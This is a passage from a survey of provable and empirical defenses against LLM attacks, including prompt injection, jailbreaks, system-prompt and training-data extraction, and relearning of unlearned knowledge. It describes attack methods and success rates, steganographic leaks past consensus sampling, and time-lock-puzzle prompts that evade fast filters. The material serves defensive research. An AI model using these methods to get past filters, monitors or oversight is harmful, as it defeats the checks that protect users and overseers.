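Each token adds to the privacy loss, so the formal guarantee for a whole document is weak. For paraphrases of up to 900 tokens, ε was between 16 and 66, and even ε = 16 allows output probabilities to differ by a factor of about 9 million (e¹⁶). As in the canary tests, the evidence that the method works comes mainly from failed attacks. The guarantee also covers only marked text, and the best automatic tagger tested missed 3.9% of people's names.

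### Limiting an injected instruction

DP-Fusion can also limit how much untrusted text affects a reply. An assistant that searches the web may retrieve a page with hidden instructions for the model, a form of prompt injection. The application can limit the page's effect by marking the page as a sensitive group.

In an appendix, Thareja and colleagues tested this on Qwen 2.5 7B. They took 100 questions with supporting passages and replaced one passage with an instruction to print a short string, such as "HELLO 3000". They used ten different strings, for 1,000 trials in all, and counted an attack as successful if the reply contained the string word for word.

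| Limit on distance | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defense | 51.2% |
| 100 | 51.9% |
| 10 | 12.8% |
| 5 | 0.2% |
| 1.0 or less | 0% |

The paper's main text reports an undefended success rate of 90% or more, but only one of the ten strings reached 90%, and the average was 51.2%.

Although the paper describes this as a defense against jailbreaks, a short printed string is much easier to detect, and probably easier to prevent, than a harmful answer in the model's own words. The researchers also marked the poisoned passage for DP-Fusion. Deleting that passage would have reduced the attack's success rate to zero without DP.

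In practice, an application would have to treat every retrieved passage as suspect. With ten passages in separate groups, the model would need eleven runs per token instead of one. These can run in parallel, so replies need not take much longer, but they use far more computing power. The limit would also apply to the passages that contain the correct answer. The appendix doesn't report whether the model still answered the questions correctly, so it is unclear how useful the system would be at the settings that stopped every attack.

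### Requests and instructions that have to matter

In an ordinary jailbreak, the suspect text is the user's own request. If DP-Fusion marked the whole request as suspect, it would keep the model's reply close to what the model would have written with no request at all. This would prevent the pupil from getting the answer to 347 × 28, but it would also prevent users from getting help with permitted questions.

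To mark only the manipulative part of a request, such as the story in which the pupil hides the sum, a developer would need a system that can recognize that part. A system that could do this reliably could also delete the part or refuse the request. DP-Fusion works for retrieved pages because the application knows where they came from, but a user's question and the trick that disguises it arrive in the same message.

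System prompts raise a similar problem, because they too have to affect the replies. Suppose the shop's assistant would recommend the house brand 20% of the time without its instruction, and the shop wants 90%. If DP limited the prompt's influence on each reply to ε = 0.1, the assistant could recommend the house brand at most 22% of the time. To reach 90%, the chance of recommending another brand must fall from 80% to 10%, a factor of eight, which requires an ε of about 2.1. After ten such replies the factor could be 8¹⁰, or about a billion, and a customer who saw them all would have little doubt about the instruction.

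Differential privacy could protect a part of the prompt that doesn't need to affect the replies, such as an API key for a map service, but OWASP already advises developers to keep keys out of the prompt.

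## Can guarantees for copyright and untrusted models limit harmful output?

Copyright holders may need less protection than differential privacy offers. A novelist, for example, mainly wants the model not to copy the novel in its replies. A weaker guarantee designed for this purpose is based on comparing the model's output probabilities with those of a model that never saw the work. Researchers have since adapted this comparison to harmful output in general.

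### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, call their guarantee near access-freeness. For each protected work C, the developer names a "safe" model that had no access to C in training. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every reply y and every protected work,

p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · safe(y | x)

If the safe model has one chance in 2³⁰⁰ of writing a certain page by accident, a model p with k = 20 has at most one chance in 2²⁸⁰. But if a user pastes the page into the prompt and asks for a copy, the safe model will produce it, and p may too. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable, since nobody blames a word processor for what its user pastes into it.

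Differential privacy restricts the trained model, while near access-freeness restricts only its replies, so a model could store its entire training set in its weights and still be near access-free. Vyas and colleagues defend the weaker standard by noting that a few leaked bits can reveal a diagnosis but are too few to infringe a copyright, and that copyright protects a work's wording, not its ideas.

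The standard is also cheaper to meet, because it requires no added noise. The developer splits the training data into two parts so that each protected work appears in only one, trains models q₁ and q₂ on them, and combines the two:

p(y | x) = min( q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x) ) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and k for that prompt is at most log₂(1/Z(x)). Suppose each model outputs its own memorized passage half the time, and both output the same ordinary text the rest of the time. Neither model ever outputs the other's passage, so the combined model outputs only the ordinary text. Z(x) is then 1/2, and k is 1.

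In a test with two 350-million-parameter language models, the combined model predicted text slightly better than the originals. But if a work appears in up to m training examples, the method may need to split the training data into m + 1 parts to ensure that one model never saw the work. That is impractical for a book as widely quoted as *Harry Potter*.

### Why the guarantee can fail

Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a near access-free model can still copy a work word for word. Suppose a user describes a book's plot, and q₁ always responds with the book's full text. The other model, q₂, has a one in a trillion chance of writing that text. The minimum of the two probabilities is one in a trillion for the book and zero for everything else. Dividing by Z(x) raises the book's probability to 100%, so the combined model always recites it. This is consistent with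 the theorem, because k for that prompt is about 40, but the user only described an idea. The example relies on a contrived training method, so it doesn't show that ordinary models behave this way.

Keeping k small for every prompt doesn't solve the problem either. Each reply can reveal up to k bits of the training data, and Cohen constructs a model from which a user can recover the whole dataset through many queries.

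Cohen also discusses experiments with VA3, an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi that repeatedly prompts an image model and keeps the output closest to a target picture. Repetition raised the rate of infringing output from 0.40% to 13.64% when the prompt was the picture's original caption, and from 8.52% to 77.36% when the prompts were optimized. The researchers had changed the protection algorithm somewhat, so the original theorem may not cover the version they attacked.

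The legal objection may be more serious. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that someone who copied a work can't defend themselves by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from elsewhere. Cohen agrees that the intended legal defense doesn't work, and thinks near access-freeness is useful only for making close copies less likely.

Cohen's alternative protects users who would be unlikely to copy a work if the model had never seen it. Differentially private training provides this protection if no more than one training item derives from any copyrighted work. The risk of copying is then roughly

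e^ε · (number of copyrighted works) · (the user's risk without access)

With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, a user willing to accept a 10% risk of copying would need their risk without access to the copyrighted works to be about three in a billion. Cohen gives one in a million, which seems to omit the factor e^ε. Cohen considers cleaning enough data hopeless for pretraining but feasible for fine-tuning on tens of thousands of items.

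### Consensus sampling

Near access-freeness does not prevent a model from giving refused answers that it can work out itself. If a tutoring model is meant to withhold the answer to 347 × 28 on a worksheet, a comparison model that never saw the worksheet can still calculate it and is just as likely to give it. To limit harmful output, the model must be compared with models that are unlikely to produce that output.

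Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, make this change. Their method combines n models, of which at least s are safe, and it works without knowing which ones. It was designed for dangers that nobody can reliably detect by reading a reply, such as a secret message hidden in ordinary text. The algorithm has a limit of R rounds:

1. Pick one of the n models at random and have it write a candidate reply y.
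2. Compute the probability that each of the n models would write y.
3. Accept y with a probability equal to the mean of the s lowest of these values divided by the mean of all n.
4. If no candidate is accepted after R rounds, give no reply.

Suppose there are three models and s = 2. If a tampered model would write a particular harmful reply 90% of the time and the other two would each do so 0.01% of the time, the algorithm accepts that reply about once in every 3,000 times it is proposed. If the three probabilities are 30%, 20% and 10%, it accepts the reply three times in four.

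The safety proof is short. Let f(y) be the mean of all n probabilities for a reply y, and g(y) the mean of the s lowest. A round proposes y with probability f(y) and accepts it with probability g(y) / f(y), so the chance that it outputs y is

f(y) · g(y) / f(y) = g(y)

Now take any set U of unsafe replies, and call a model's probability of writing something in U its risk. With at most R rounds, the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the sum of g(y) over U. For each reply, the mean of the s lowest probabilities can't exceed the mean for any other choice of s models, including the s models with the lowest risk. Adding up over U gives

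chance of an unsafe output ≤ R · (mean risk of the s safest models)

With R = 10 and a mean risk of 0.0001, the limit is 0.001, however badly the remaining models behave. The proof holds for every set U, so nobody has to define in advance what is unsafe.

The algorithm's drawback is that it sometimes gives no reply. If each round has a 30% chance of producing an accepted candidate, all ten rounds fail with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%. Using five rounds would halve the risk limit to 0.0005 but raise the abstention rate to about 17%. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method can improve either the worst-case risk or the abstention rate without worsening the other.

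### When models disagree, or fail together

Consensus sampling needs safe models that often assign similar probabilities to the same reply. Two good models may word the same explanation differently, and over a long reply even small differences in style can leave almost no overlap between the replies they are likely to produce. Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation. They expect more agreement on short, tightly specified answers, such as yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas.

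Their main demonstration avoids the difficulty. They used the image model Janus-Pro-7B as two ordinary sources and, as a third, a modified version that hid a made-up card number in each picture. Over 30 prompts, the algorithm never returned a picture with a hidden number, and at R = 4 it always returned a picture. But the two ordinary sources agreed perfectly because they were the same model, and the third was easy to catch because it gave its own picture a probability of 1.

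The guarantee also applies to only one query at a time. An unsafe model can pass at most log₂(R + 1) bits through each reply, or about 3.5 bits when R = 10. Each card number in the experiment took 67 bits, so the theorem doesn't rule out leaking one over 20 replies.

Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model) than against jailbreaks. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than n − s of the models, but a jailbreak often works on many models without any tampering. If a jailbreak raises every model's risk to 50%, a limit of ten times the mean risk is above 100% and therefore provides no protection.

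A follow-up from December 2025, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), removes the option to abstain. If all R rounds fail, its algorithm, Reliable Consensus Sampling, returns one of the rejected candidates. The limit on risk becomes

R · (mean risk of the s safest models) + (1 − Z)^R · ρ

where Z is the chance that a round succeeds and ρ is the chance that the fallback reply is unsafe. The paper calls the second term negligible, but it often won't be. In the earlier example, the fallback comes into play 2.8% of the time. If one fallback reply in ten is unsafe, that adds 0.28%, almost three times the original limit of 0.1%.

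The paper's simulations show the same trade-off. The paper reports how often a query gets a reply from a safe model and how often it gets no reply. The remaining queries must get replies from unsafe models.

| Situation | Algorithm | Reply from a safe model | Reply from an unsafe model | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models in the minority | Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
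| Unsafe models in the minority | Reliable version | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Consensus sampling | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Reliable version | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

The paper presents this as a large gain in safety because it counts an abstention as a failure. The new version is far more useful, and a larger share of its replies come from safe models, but a user is also about twice as likely to receive a reply from an unsafe one. A developer who would rather give no answer than a dangerous one is better off with the original version.

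### Keeping a model on topic

A company with a narrow application can use a reference model that has never learned about anything else. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, pair a capable model L with a small guide model G, trained only on text from the intended domain. For a shop's assistant, that might be past conversations with customers. L reads the user's prompt x and proposes a reply y of N tokens. The system accepts it if

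log₂[ L(y | x) / G(y) ] ≤ b · N

where b is a limit the developer chooses. After T rejections, the system declines to answer. The chance of any particular reply is then at most

2^(b·N) · T · G(y)

whatever the prompt. The guide never reads the prompt, so no wording can manipulate it.

For example, suppose b = 5, T = 1 and each reply is 20 tokens long. If the guide gives an off-topic reply a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰, the system will produce it with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If the guide gives an on-topic reply a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰, the limit is above 1, so it doesn't restrict the reply.

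This limit applies to one exact reply, but a forbidden answer can be worded in a vast number of ways. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't add up the limits for all of them, so they estimate the highest one from a sample of off-topic replies. They suggest that a service handling ten requests a second could aim for a limit of about one in a billion, which would allow roughly one forbidden reply a year. That is right for a single wording, but if a thousand wordings each reached the limit, the service could produce almost one forbidden reply a day.

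The guide also can't detect harmful text within the permitted subject. A medical assistant's guide has to assign high probability to medical language, including some that would be dangerous in the wrong answer.

### Voting over altered prompts

Certified smoothing works on the prompt, whereas the guarantees discussed so far compare output probabilities. The SmoothLLM defense makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. The idea is that a few changes will break an optimized jailbreak. SmoothLLM's original proof assumed that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, because real attacks become less successful gradually as more characters change. It offers a weaker guarantee that allows for some attacks to succeed even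 after that many changes.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, add a step that repairs each damaged copy, for example by paraphrasing it, before the model reads it. They prove that the majority of N copies will lead to a refusal with probability at least 1 − ε if each copy does so with probability

α ≥ 1/2 + √( ln(1/ε) / (2N) )

For a 95% chance of refusal, α must be at least 89% with ten copies, or 62% with a hundred. The theorem therefore assumes most of what a defender wants to prove, that a typical altered copy of a jailbreak fails. If α is below 50%, adding copies makes refusal less likely.

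The experiments show how often the assumption fails. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the AutoDAN-Turbo attack succeeded 64% of the time without the defense and 31% with it. A version of PAIR adapted to the defense succeeded 16% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 22% on Vicuna, another old model. These are real improvements, and the defense reduced usefulness only slightly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy at following instructions fell from 63.2% to 61.2%, compared with 44.0% under SmoothLLM. But most readers would expect far more from a "guaranteed" defense.

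Another version assumes the attacker has changed only a limited part of the prompt. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) classifies random subsets of a prompt's tokens and certifies that its verdict won't change if an attacker edits up to a certain number of them. If the attacker edits 2 of 50 tokens and each subset keeps 10, about 64% of the subsets contain neither edit. Smaller subsets are more likely to contain no edits but preserve less of the prompt's meaning.

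An attacker who rewrites a request as a story changes nearly every word, leaving no fragile part for the defense to break. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of certified defenses, points out that when an attack doesn't take the form a certificate assumes, the certificate doesn't apply and the user gets whatever the undefended model would have written.

### Which attacks the guarantees cover

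| Guarantee | What it assumes | What it limits | Where it can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near access-freeness | For each work, a comparison model that never saw it | The probability of a reply to one prompt, relative to that model | Extraction of protected passages |
| Consensus sampling | At least s models with low risk, which agree often enough to answer | The chance of an unsafe reply to one query | Any of the four attacks, if it fails on at least s models |
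| Domain certification | A guide model that finds forbidden replies very improbable | The chance of each exact reply, for any prompt | Jailbreaks and extraction that lead off topic |
| Certified smoothing | Altered copies that the model usually refuses, or few edited tokens | The chance that an attack changes the verdict | Jailbreaks with fragile wording |

Domain certification may suit memorized text better than jailbreaks, although Emde and colleagues designed it to keep models on topic. A page of *Harry Potter* has one exact wording, so limiting the probability of each single reply is close to what a copyright holder wants. Consensus sampling would protect a book that only one of the models had memorized. It would protect *Harry Potter* less, since Ahmed and colleagues extracted most of the first book from three companies' models.

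System prompts get little protection from any of the four. In consensus sampling, every model would normally receive the same prompt, so they might all give a reply that repeats it. A shop's guide model would assign high probability to much of a prompt about the shop's products. Smoothing doesn't help against a plain request for a translation, because such a request still works when its wording changes slightly.

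None of these guarantees removes knowledge from a model, so none is a form of unlearning. Unlike differential privacy, all four also depend on the developer controlling how the system produces replies, because someone who downloads the weights can run a single model without the comparison or the vote.

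## Which defenses work against more than one attack?

Someone who downloads a model can switch off any filter around it, but can't recover text the model never learned. The point at which a defense acts therefore limits which attackers it can stop.

Researchers use two tests to see whether a defense works against more than one attack. In the first, they train a model to resist one attack and then try a different attack on the same model. In the second, they apply the defense separately to each attack and show that it works against several. Only the first test shows whether training against one attack also protects the model against another.

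### Leaving text out before training

Removing duplicates from the training data is the simplest defense. Carlini and colleagues' results suggest that it reduces extraction, but it does little against the other three attacks. A model still learns a fact that a thousand documents state in different words, and a system prompt isn't in the training data.

Developers can also remove a whole subject from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out documents on potentially hazardous biology. Their strictest filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a small classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers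 saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. Fine-tuning on the papers took only about 17 hours on two processors, so computing power is not much of an obstacle. They think the need for good training data may be a bigger one, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

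Filtering the training data removes knowledge of a topic, but the model can still use information about that topic in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking, a later stage of training that disrupts a model's processing of a topic, largely prevented this. But no defense or combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. However, a person who can find the right text may not need the model's help.

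Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behavior. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak. They suggest that filtering can stop a model from learning precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not from developing a general willingness to comply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviors.

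A model can still be trained to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of its training data, but how well this works may depend on the filtering method. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens inside them. After refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The test used plain questions, so it doesn't show whether these refusals would survive a jailbreak.

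### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also train on the documents that a filter removes, but to make the model less likely to predict such text. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they take one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of those documents. They then count how many tokens of medical papers an attacker must fine-tune on before the model predicts such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data does. The table gives the results for models with about 1 billion parameters.

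| Defense | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

The advantage of suppression over document filtering grew with model size, from 3 times at 113 million parameters to 20 times here. The protection is still weak in absolute terms, because 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the amount used in pretraining. The suppressed model also lost its advantage over token filtering on medical exam questions when the researchers continued the attack.

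The 0.10 million tokens for document filtering can't be compared directly with the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two studies measured different things. The first measured how well a model predicts medical papers, which can improve as the model picks up their style and vocabulary. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether models could answer factual questions, and its models were much larger.

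### Teaching a model whose instructions come first

Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above text from websites and tools. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow lower-ranked instructions that were compatible with the higher-ranked ones. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to answer as if the lower-ranked one weren't there, or to refuse.

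The researchers deliberately left jailbreaks out of the training data, yet robustness to them rose by more than 30%, while defense against system prompt extraction improved by 63%. Respect for the instruction hierarchy may not explain the gain on jailbreaks. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers put the jailbreak text in the system message, which has the highest authority, so a model that followed the hierarchy should have obeyed it. The model may instead have learned to refuse manipulative wording in general, since it also refused more harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. It refused more harmless questions about its system prompt too.

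OpenAI later repeated the idea on a newer model. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5 Mini to follow simple rules, such as keeping a PIN secret, while another model searched for user messages that would make it break them. They chose rules that a short program could check and left out jailbreaks, which are harder to grade. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. In one test, the system prompt contained the answer to a math problem and the user tried to get it. The model protected the answer 96% of the time before the training and 99% after.

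The training also helped with harmful requests. When the system prompt contained a safety policy, the training cut unsafe replies in difficult conversations from 6.6% to 0.7%, and the model stayed about as helpful. The policy turns a harmful request into a conflict between instructions, which the model had learned to handle. This approach would not stop someone who downloads a model, because that person writes the system prompt.

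Instruction-hierarchy training makes attacks harder but doesn't stop them all. In the hardest test, 127 paid workers could revise their attacks and earned bounties for successes. They broke the original model on 36.2% of tasks and the trained one on 11.7%, even though they made more attempts against the trained one. An attacking model trained against the improved GPT-5 Mini succeeded more and more often as its training went on.

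To avoid false refusals, Guo and colleagues also trained their model on harmless requests that looked forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system prompt described as not confidential. Without those examples, the model was slightly more robust, but its helpfulness score on safety-related conversations was 61.3% instead of 77.3%.

Neither study tested memorized text or unlearned knowledge. A developer could add a rule against reciting books to the system prompt, and a model trained this way would probably follow it more reliably, but the text would still be in the weights.

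### Training against disturbed activations

Ordinary adversarial training looks for prompts that make a model misbehave and then trains the model to resist them. Latent adversarial training changes the model's activations directly. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, repeat two steps for each request, which comes with a safe reply and a harmful one:

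1. Find a small change δ to the activations that makes the harmful reply as likely as possible.
2. With δ in place, update the weights to make the safe reply more likely.

Latent training teaches a model to resist disturbances to its internal states. If different jailbreaks push the model into similar states, resisting one disturbance may protect against many prompts. The table shows attack success rates on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The defense in the last column also includes adversarial training on the model's input representations, which may account for some of the improvement.

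| Attack | Original model | More refusal training | Refusal training with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Supplying the start of a harmful reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The model's score on MMLU fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the researchers could still find jailbreaks by hand. They also used the method to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger and to make unlearned knowledge harder to relearn. The method is versatile, but they trained separately for each use, so the results don't show that a model hardened against jailbreaks also keeps its unlearned facts hidden.

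### One method for refusals and unlearning

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) defends against jailbreaks with an idea similar to RMU's. It trains the model so that its activations on harmful text point in a different direction from before, while those on harmless text stay the same. Neither method has to teach the model a particular refusal, so both can be used for unlearning and for defending against jailbreaks. Che and colleagues used circuit breakers for unlearning, under the name representation rerouting.

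Both uses leave the original knowledge in the model, where it is easy to recover. Che and colleagues recovered most of it by attacking the model's internals, and O'Brien and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking. Circuit breaking works better when added to filtered pretraining data. The combination resisted activation attacks and prompts with worked examples better than filtering alone.

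*Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) reports a clearer case of transfer. It used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) to help NPO's unlearning survive changes to the weights, then attacked the model with optimized prompts. Plain NPO lost much of its effect under this attack, while NPO with SAM lost none. The paper attributes plain NPO's loss to how little it had changed the first few tokens of the answers, a weakness Qi and colleagues also found in refusal training. However, Xiao and colleagues found that SAM's protection against relearning varies between settings, so its benefit against prompts may vary too.

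Rezkellah and Dakhmouche (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Meets Adversarial Robustness via Constrained Interventions on LLMs*, try to achieve unlearning and resistance to jailbreaks with one kind of weight edit. For each layer, they look for the smallest change δ that keeps the layer's output o at least a distance ε from every forbidden concept c:

minimize ‖δ‖² subject to ‖o − c‖ ≥ ε for every c

On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, this cut attack success from 11% to 0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 30% to 5.9% for Mistral 7B and from 22% to 2.5% for Gemma 2B. An attack counted as successful only if the model produced the exact target word or sentence, so a harmful answer worded differently would have counted as a failed attack.

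The evidence for unlearning is much weaker. The only measure is perplexity, the inverse of the average probability a model gives each token. Perplexity on forbidden text from HarmBench rose from 10.1 to 13 in a Llama model, so the average probability fell only from about 10% to 8%. The researchers didn't try to recover the forbidden content.

### Filters around the model

Nayan and colleagues built AdvGuard, a specialized deployment filter that detects system prompt extraction. It checks each query separately, then links it to the most similar earlier query in the session and looks for clusters that resemble repeated probing. AdvGuard caught 99.98% of attacks on average when tested on a family of extraction attacks left out of its training. It also wrongly flagged up to 3.4% of harmless queries, so a service that receives 10,000 such queries a day could block up to 340 of them. Nayan and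 colleagues state that AdvGuard is not designed to detect jailbreaks.

Guo and colleagues tested a more general output monitor, which checks whether a reply breaks any higher-ranked instruction. It reduced the paid workers' success rate from 11.7% to 7.1%. The monitor and several other safeguards helped the trained model much less on fixed sets of attacks, and some made it less robust, so the benefits of separate defenses don't simply add up. For example, repeating the developer's instructions after the user's message helped the original GPT-5 Mini but made little difference once the model had learned the instruction hierarchy.

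Filters that look for exact copies have similar trouble protecting training data and system prompts. In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2023) built a filter that blocks every exact match with the training data, but models still produced near-copies, especially when the prompt was in a slightly different style. The system prompt filter that Nayan and colleagues tested let much of the meaning through. Decomposition attacks can also get past filters that judge each message separately.

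### Why a weak filter can't protect every model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some attacks will get past any filter that is much faster than the model it protects. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a kind of encryption that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of computing. In the classic design, opening the puzzle means squaring a number T times in a row and keeping only the remainder after division by N, where N is the product of two large primes. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut, but as far as anyone knows, everybody else has to do all T steps.

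The attack then works as follows:

1. The attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle, which looks like a string of random digits.
2. Software that writes innocent prompts normally chooses its words at random. The attacker uses the puzzle's digits to make those choices, so the result reads like any other innocent prompt.
3. The model recovers the digits from the wording, solves the puzzle and carries out the request.
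4. A filter that can't afford T steps has no way to tell this prompt from an innocent one.

Unlike ordinary models, the model in the proof is built to solve such puzzles. The theorem therefore shows that no fast filter can protect every possible model, not that filters fail on the models people use today. But a milder form of the problem has already appeared in Wei and colleagues' tests, where GPT-4 followed encoded requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read. A filter as weak as GPT-3.5 Turbo would probably have missed them.

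A second theorem shows that, for some definitions of harm, even an output filter with more computing power than the model can't distinguish harmful replies from safe ones. The proof again relies on a convenient case, here a definition of harm that is hard to check, so it doesn't rule out filters for outputs that are easy to check, such as an exact copy of a system prompt.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters can't make a model safe if they treat it as a black box. Their results don't rule out filters that read the model's activations. Circuit breaking might help such filters, because it often makes activations on harmful text much larger, and a filter could detect that and stop the reply. The first theorem also doesn't apply to a filter as powerful as the model, such as Guo and colleagues' monitor, which was a second copy of the same model. Running such a filter adds considerable computation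 to each reply.

### Prompt wording, rate limits and hidden signals

Developers can also change the system prompt. Sahu and colleagues had a reasoning model rewrite each prompt once, after which requests to output the prompt in another format succeeded much less often. The rewriting didn't need rules against that particular attack. Guo and colleagues found that a safety policy in the prompt can also help against harmful requests, so careful wording has some value against two of the attacks.

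Rate limits should work against any attack that needs many attempts. A limit of 200 attempts would have stopped both jailbreaks that Ahmed and colleagues used to extract *Harry Potter*, unless they had used several accounts. It would not have protected the two models that didn't have to be jailbroken.

Hiding token probabilities and reasoning is one of the few defenses that researchers have tested against three of the attacks together. In Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments on older models, attackers who saw only the answers needed many times more queries. This defense causes no false refusals, but customers lose information they may have good reasons to want.

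### Defenses that create new leaks

A filter that blocks only exact training text also reveals what is in the training data, because an attacker can ask the model to repeat a passage and a blocked reply suggests that the passage was there. The same method can confirm a guess about a system prompt. Au and colleagues showed that unlearning can expose the deleted topic when it makes a model refuse conspicuously. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* found that a firmer instruction to protect a secret can also make the secret easier to infer from the rest of the output. A test of a defense therefore needs to check what its refusals reveal as well as what it blocks.

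The table below compares the defenses. "Tested" means at least one experiment found some benefit against that attack, and "expected" means the way the defense works suggests a benefit that these studies did not test.

| Defense | Training-data extraction | System prompt extraction | Attacks on unlearning | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | Tested | None | Little expected | None |
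| Filtering a subject from pretraining data | Expected, for the removed text | None | Tested, as a replacement for unlearning | Expected for stored facts only |
| Suppression during pretraining | Expected, for the suppressed text | None | Tested against fine-tuning | Expected for stored facts only |
| Instruction-hierarchy training | Expected, if the prompt forbids reciting | Tested | Expected, if the prompt forbids the topic | Tested, without jailbreaks in training |
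| Latent adversarial training | Unclear | Unclear | Tested, with separate training | Tested |
| Circuit breaking | Unclear | None | Tested, but fine-tuning undoes it | Tested |
| Unlearning with SAM | Expected, for the forgotten text | None | Tested against fine-tuning and prompts | Expected for stored facts only |
| Constrained weight edits | Unclear | None | Weakly tested, by perplexity only | Tested |
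| Input and output classifiers | Tested, with gaps | Tested | Expected | Tested |
| Exact-match filters | Tested, but near-copies escape | Tested, but much of the meaning escapes | Little expected | None |
| Careful prompt wording | Expected | Tested | Little expected | Tested, with a safety policy |
| Rate limits | Expected | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Hiding token probabilities and reasoning | Expected | Tested | Tested | Tested |

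## Can the same tests measure all four?

Testers can overrate a defense if their test is weak, or an attack if they count the wrong replies. For all four attacks, they need to know whether a reply came from something the model was withholding and how much effort it took to get that reply.

### False successes and how to catch them

A reply can meet the usual standard for each attack without revealing anything hidden.

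| Attack | Usual standard | What can cause a false success | Control that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data extraction | At least 50 matching tokens | Predictable wording; text supplied by the prompt | The same test on similar text written after training ended |
| System prompt extraction | Similarity to the real prompt | A plausible invention | The same attack with the prompt removed or replaced; a random code |
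| Attacks on unlearning | Accuracy on the forgotten questions | Guessing; hints in the prompt; new learning | The same attack on a model that never learned the facts; facts left out of the fine-tuning data |
| Jailbreak | A judge's verdict | A reply that sounds compliant but is wrong or useless | Human verdicts; questions with known answers |

A match much shorter than 50 tokens, or about 37 English words, is weak evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after that data ended. When the model had to produce only the next ten tokens, it completed 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the new ones. It can't have memorized the new ones, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction may have been ordinary prediction. When it had to produce 50 tokens, the rates were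 0.74% and 0.04%.

A long match doesn't show that a model memorized a text if the prompt supplied it. A chat version of OLMo 2 copied training text and new text equally often when asked to repeat a passage. A prompt can also supply the text less obviously. One method searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a given quotation. It got Llama 2 13B to produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also a remark that a basketball player made years after the model was trained.

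Cooper and colleagues turn this kind of comparison into a formal test. They give each passage a score, such as the probability that the model will produce it, and score N control passages in the same way. For the passage under test, they then calculate

(1 + number of control scores at least as high) / (N + 1)

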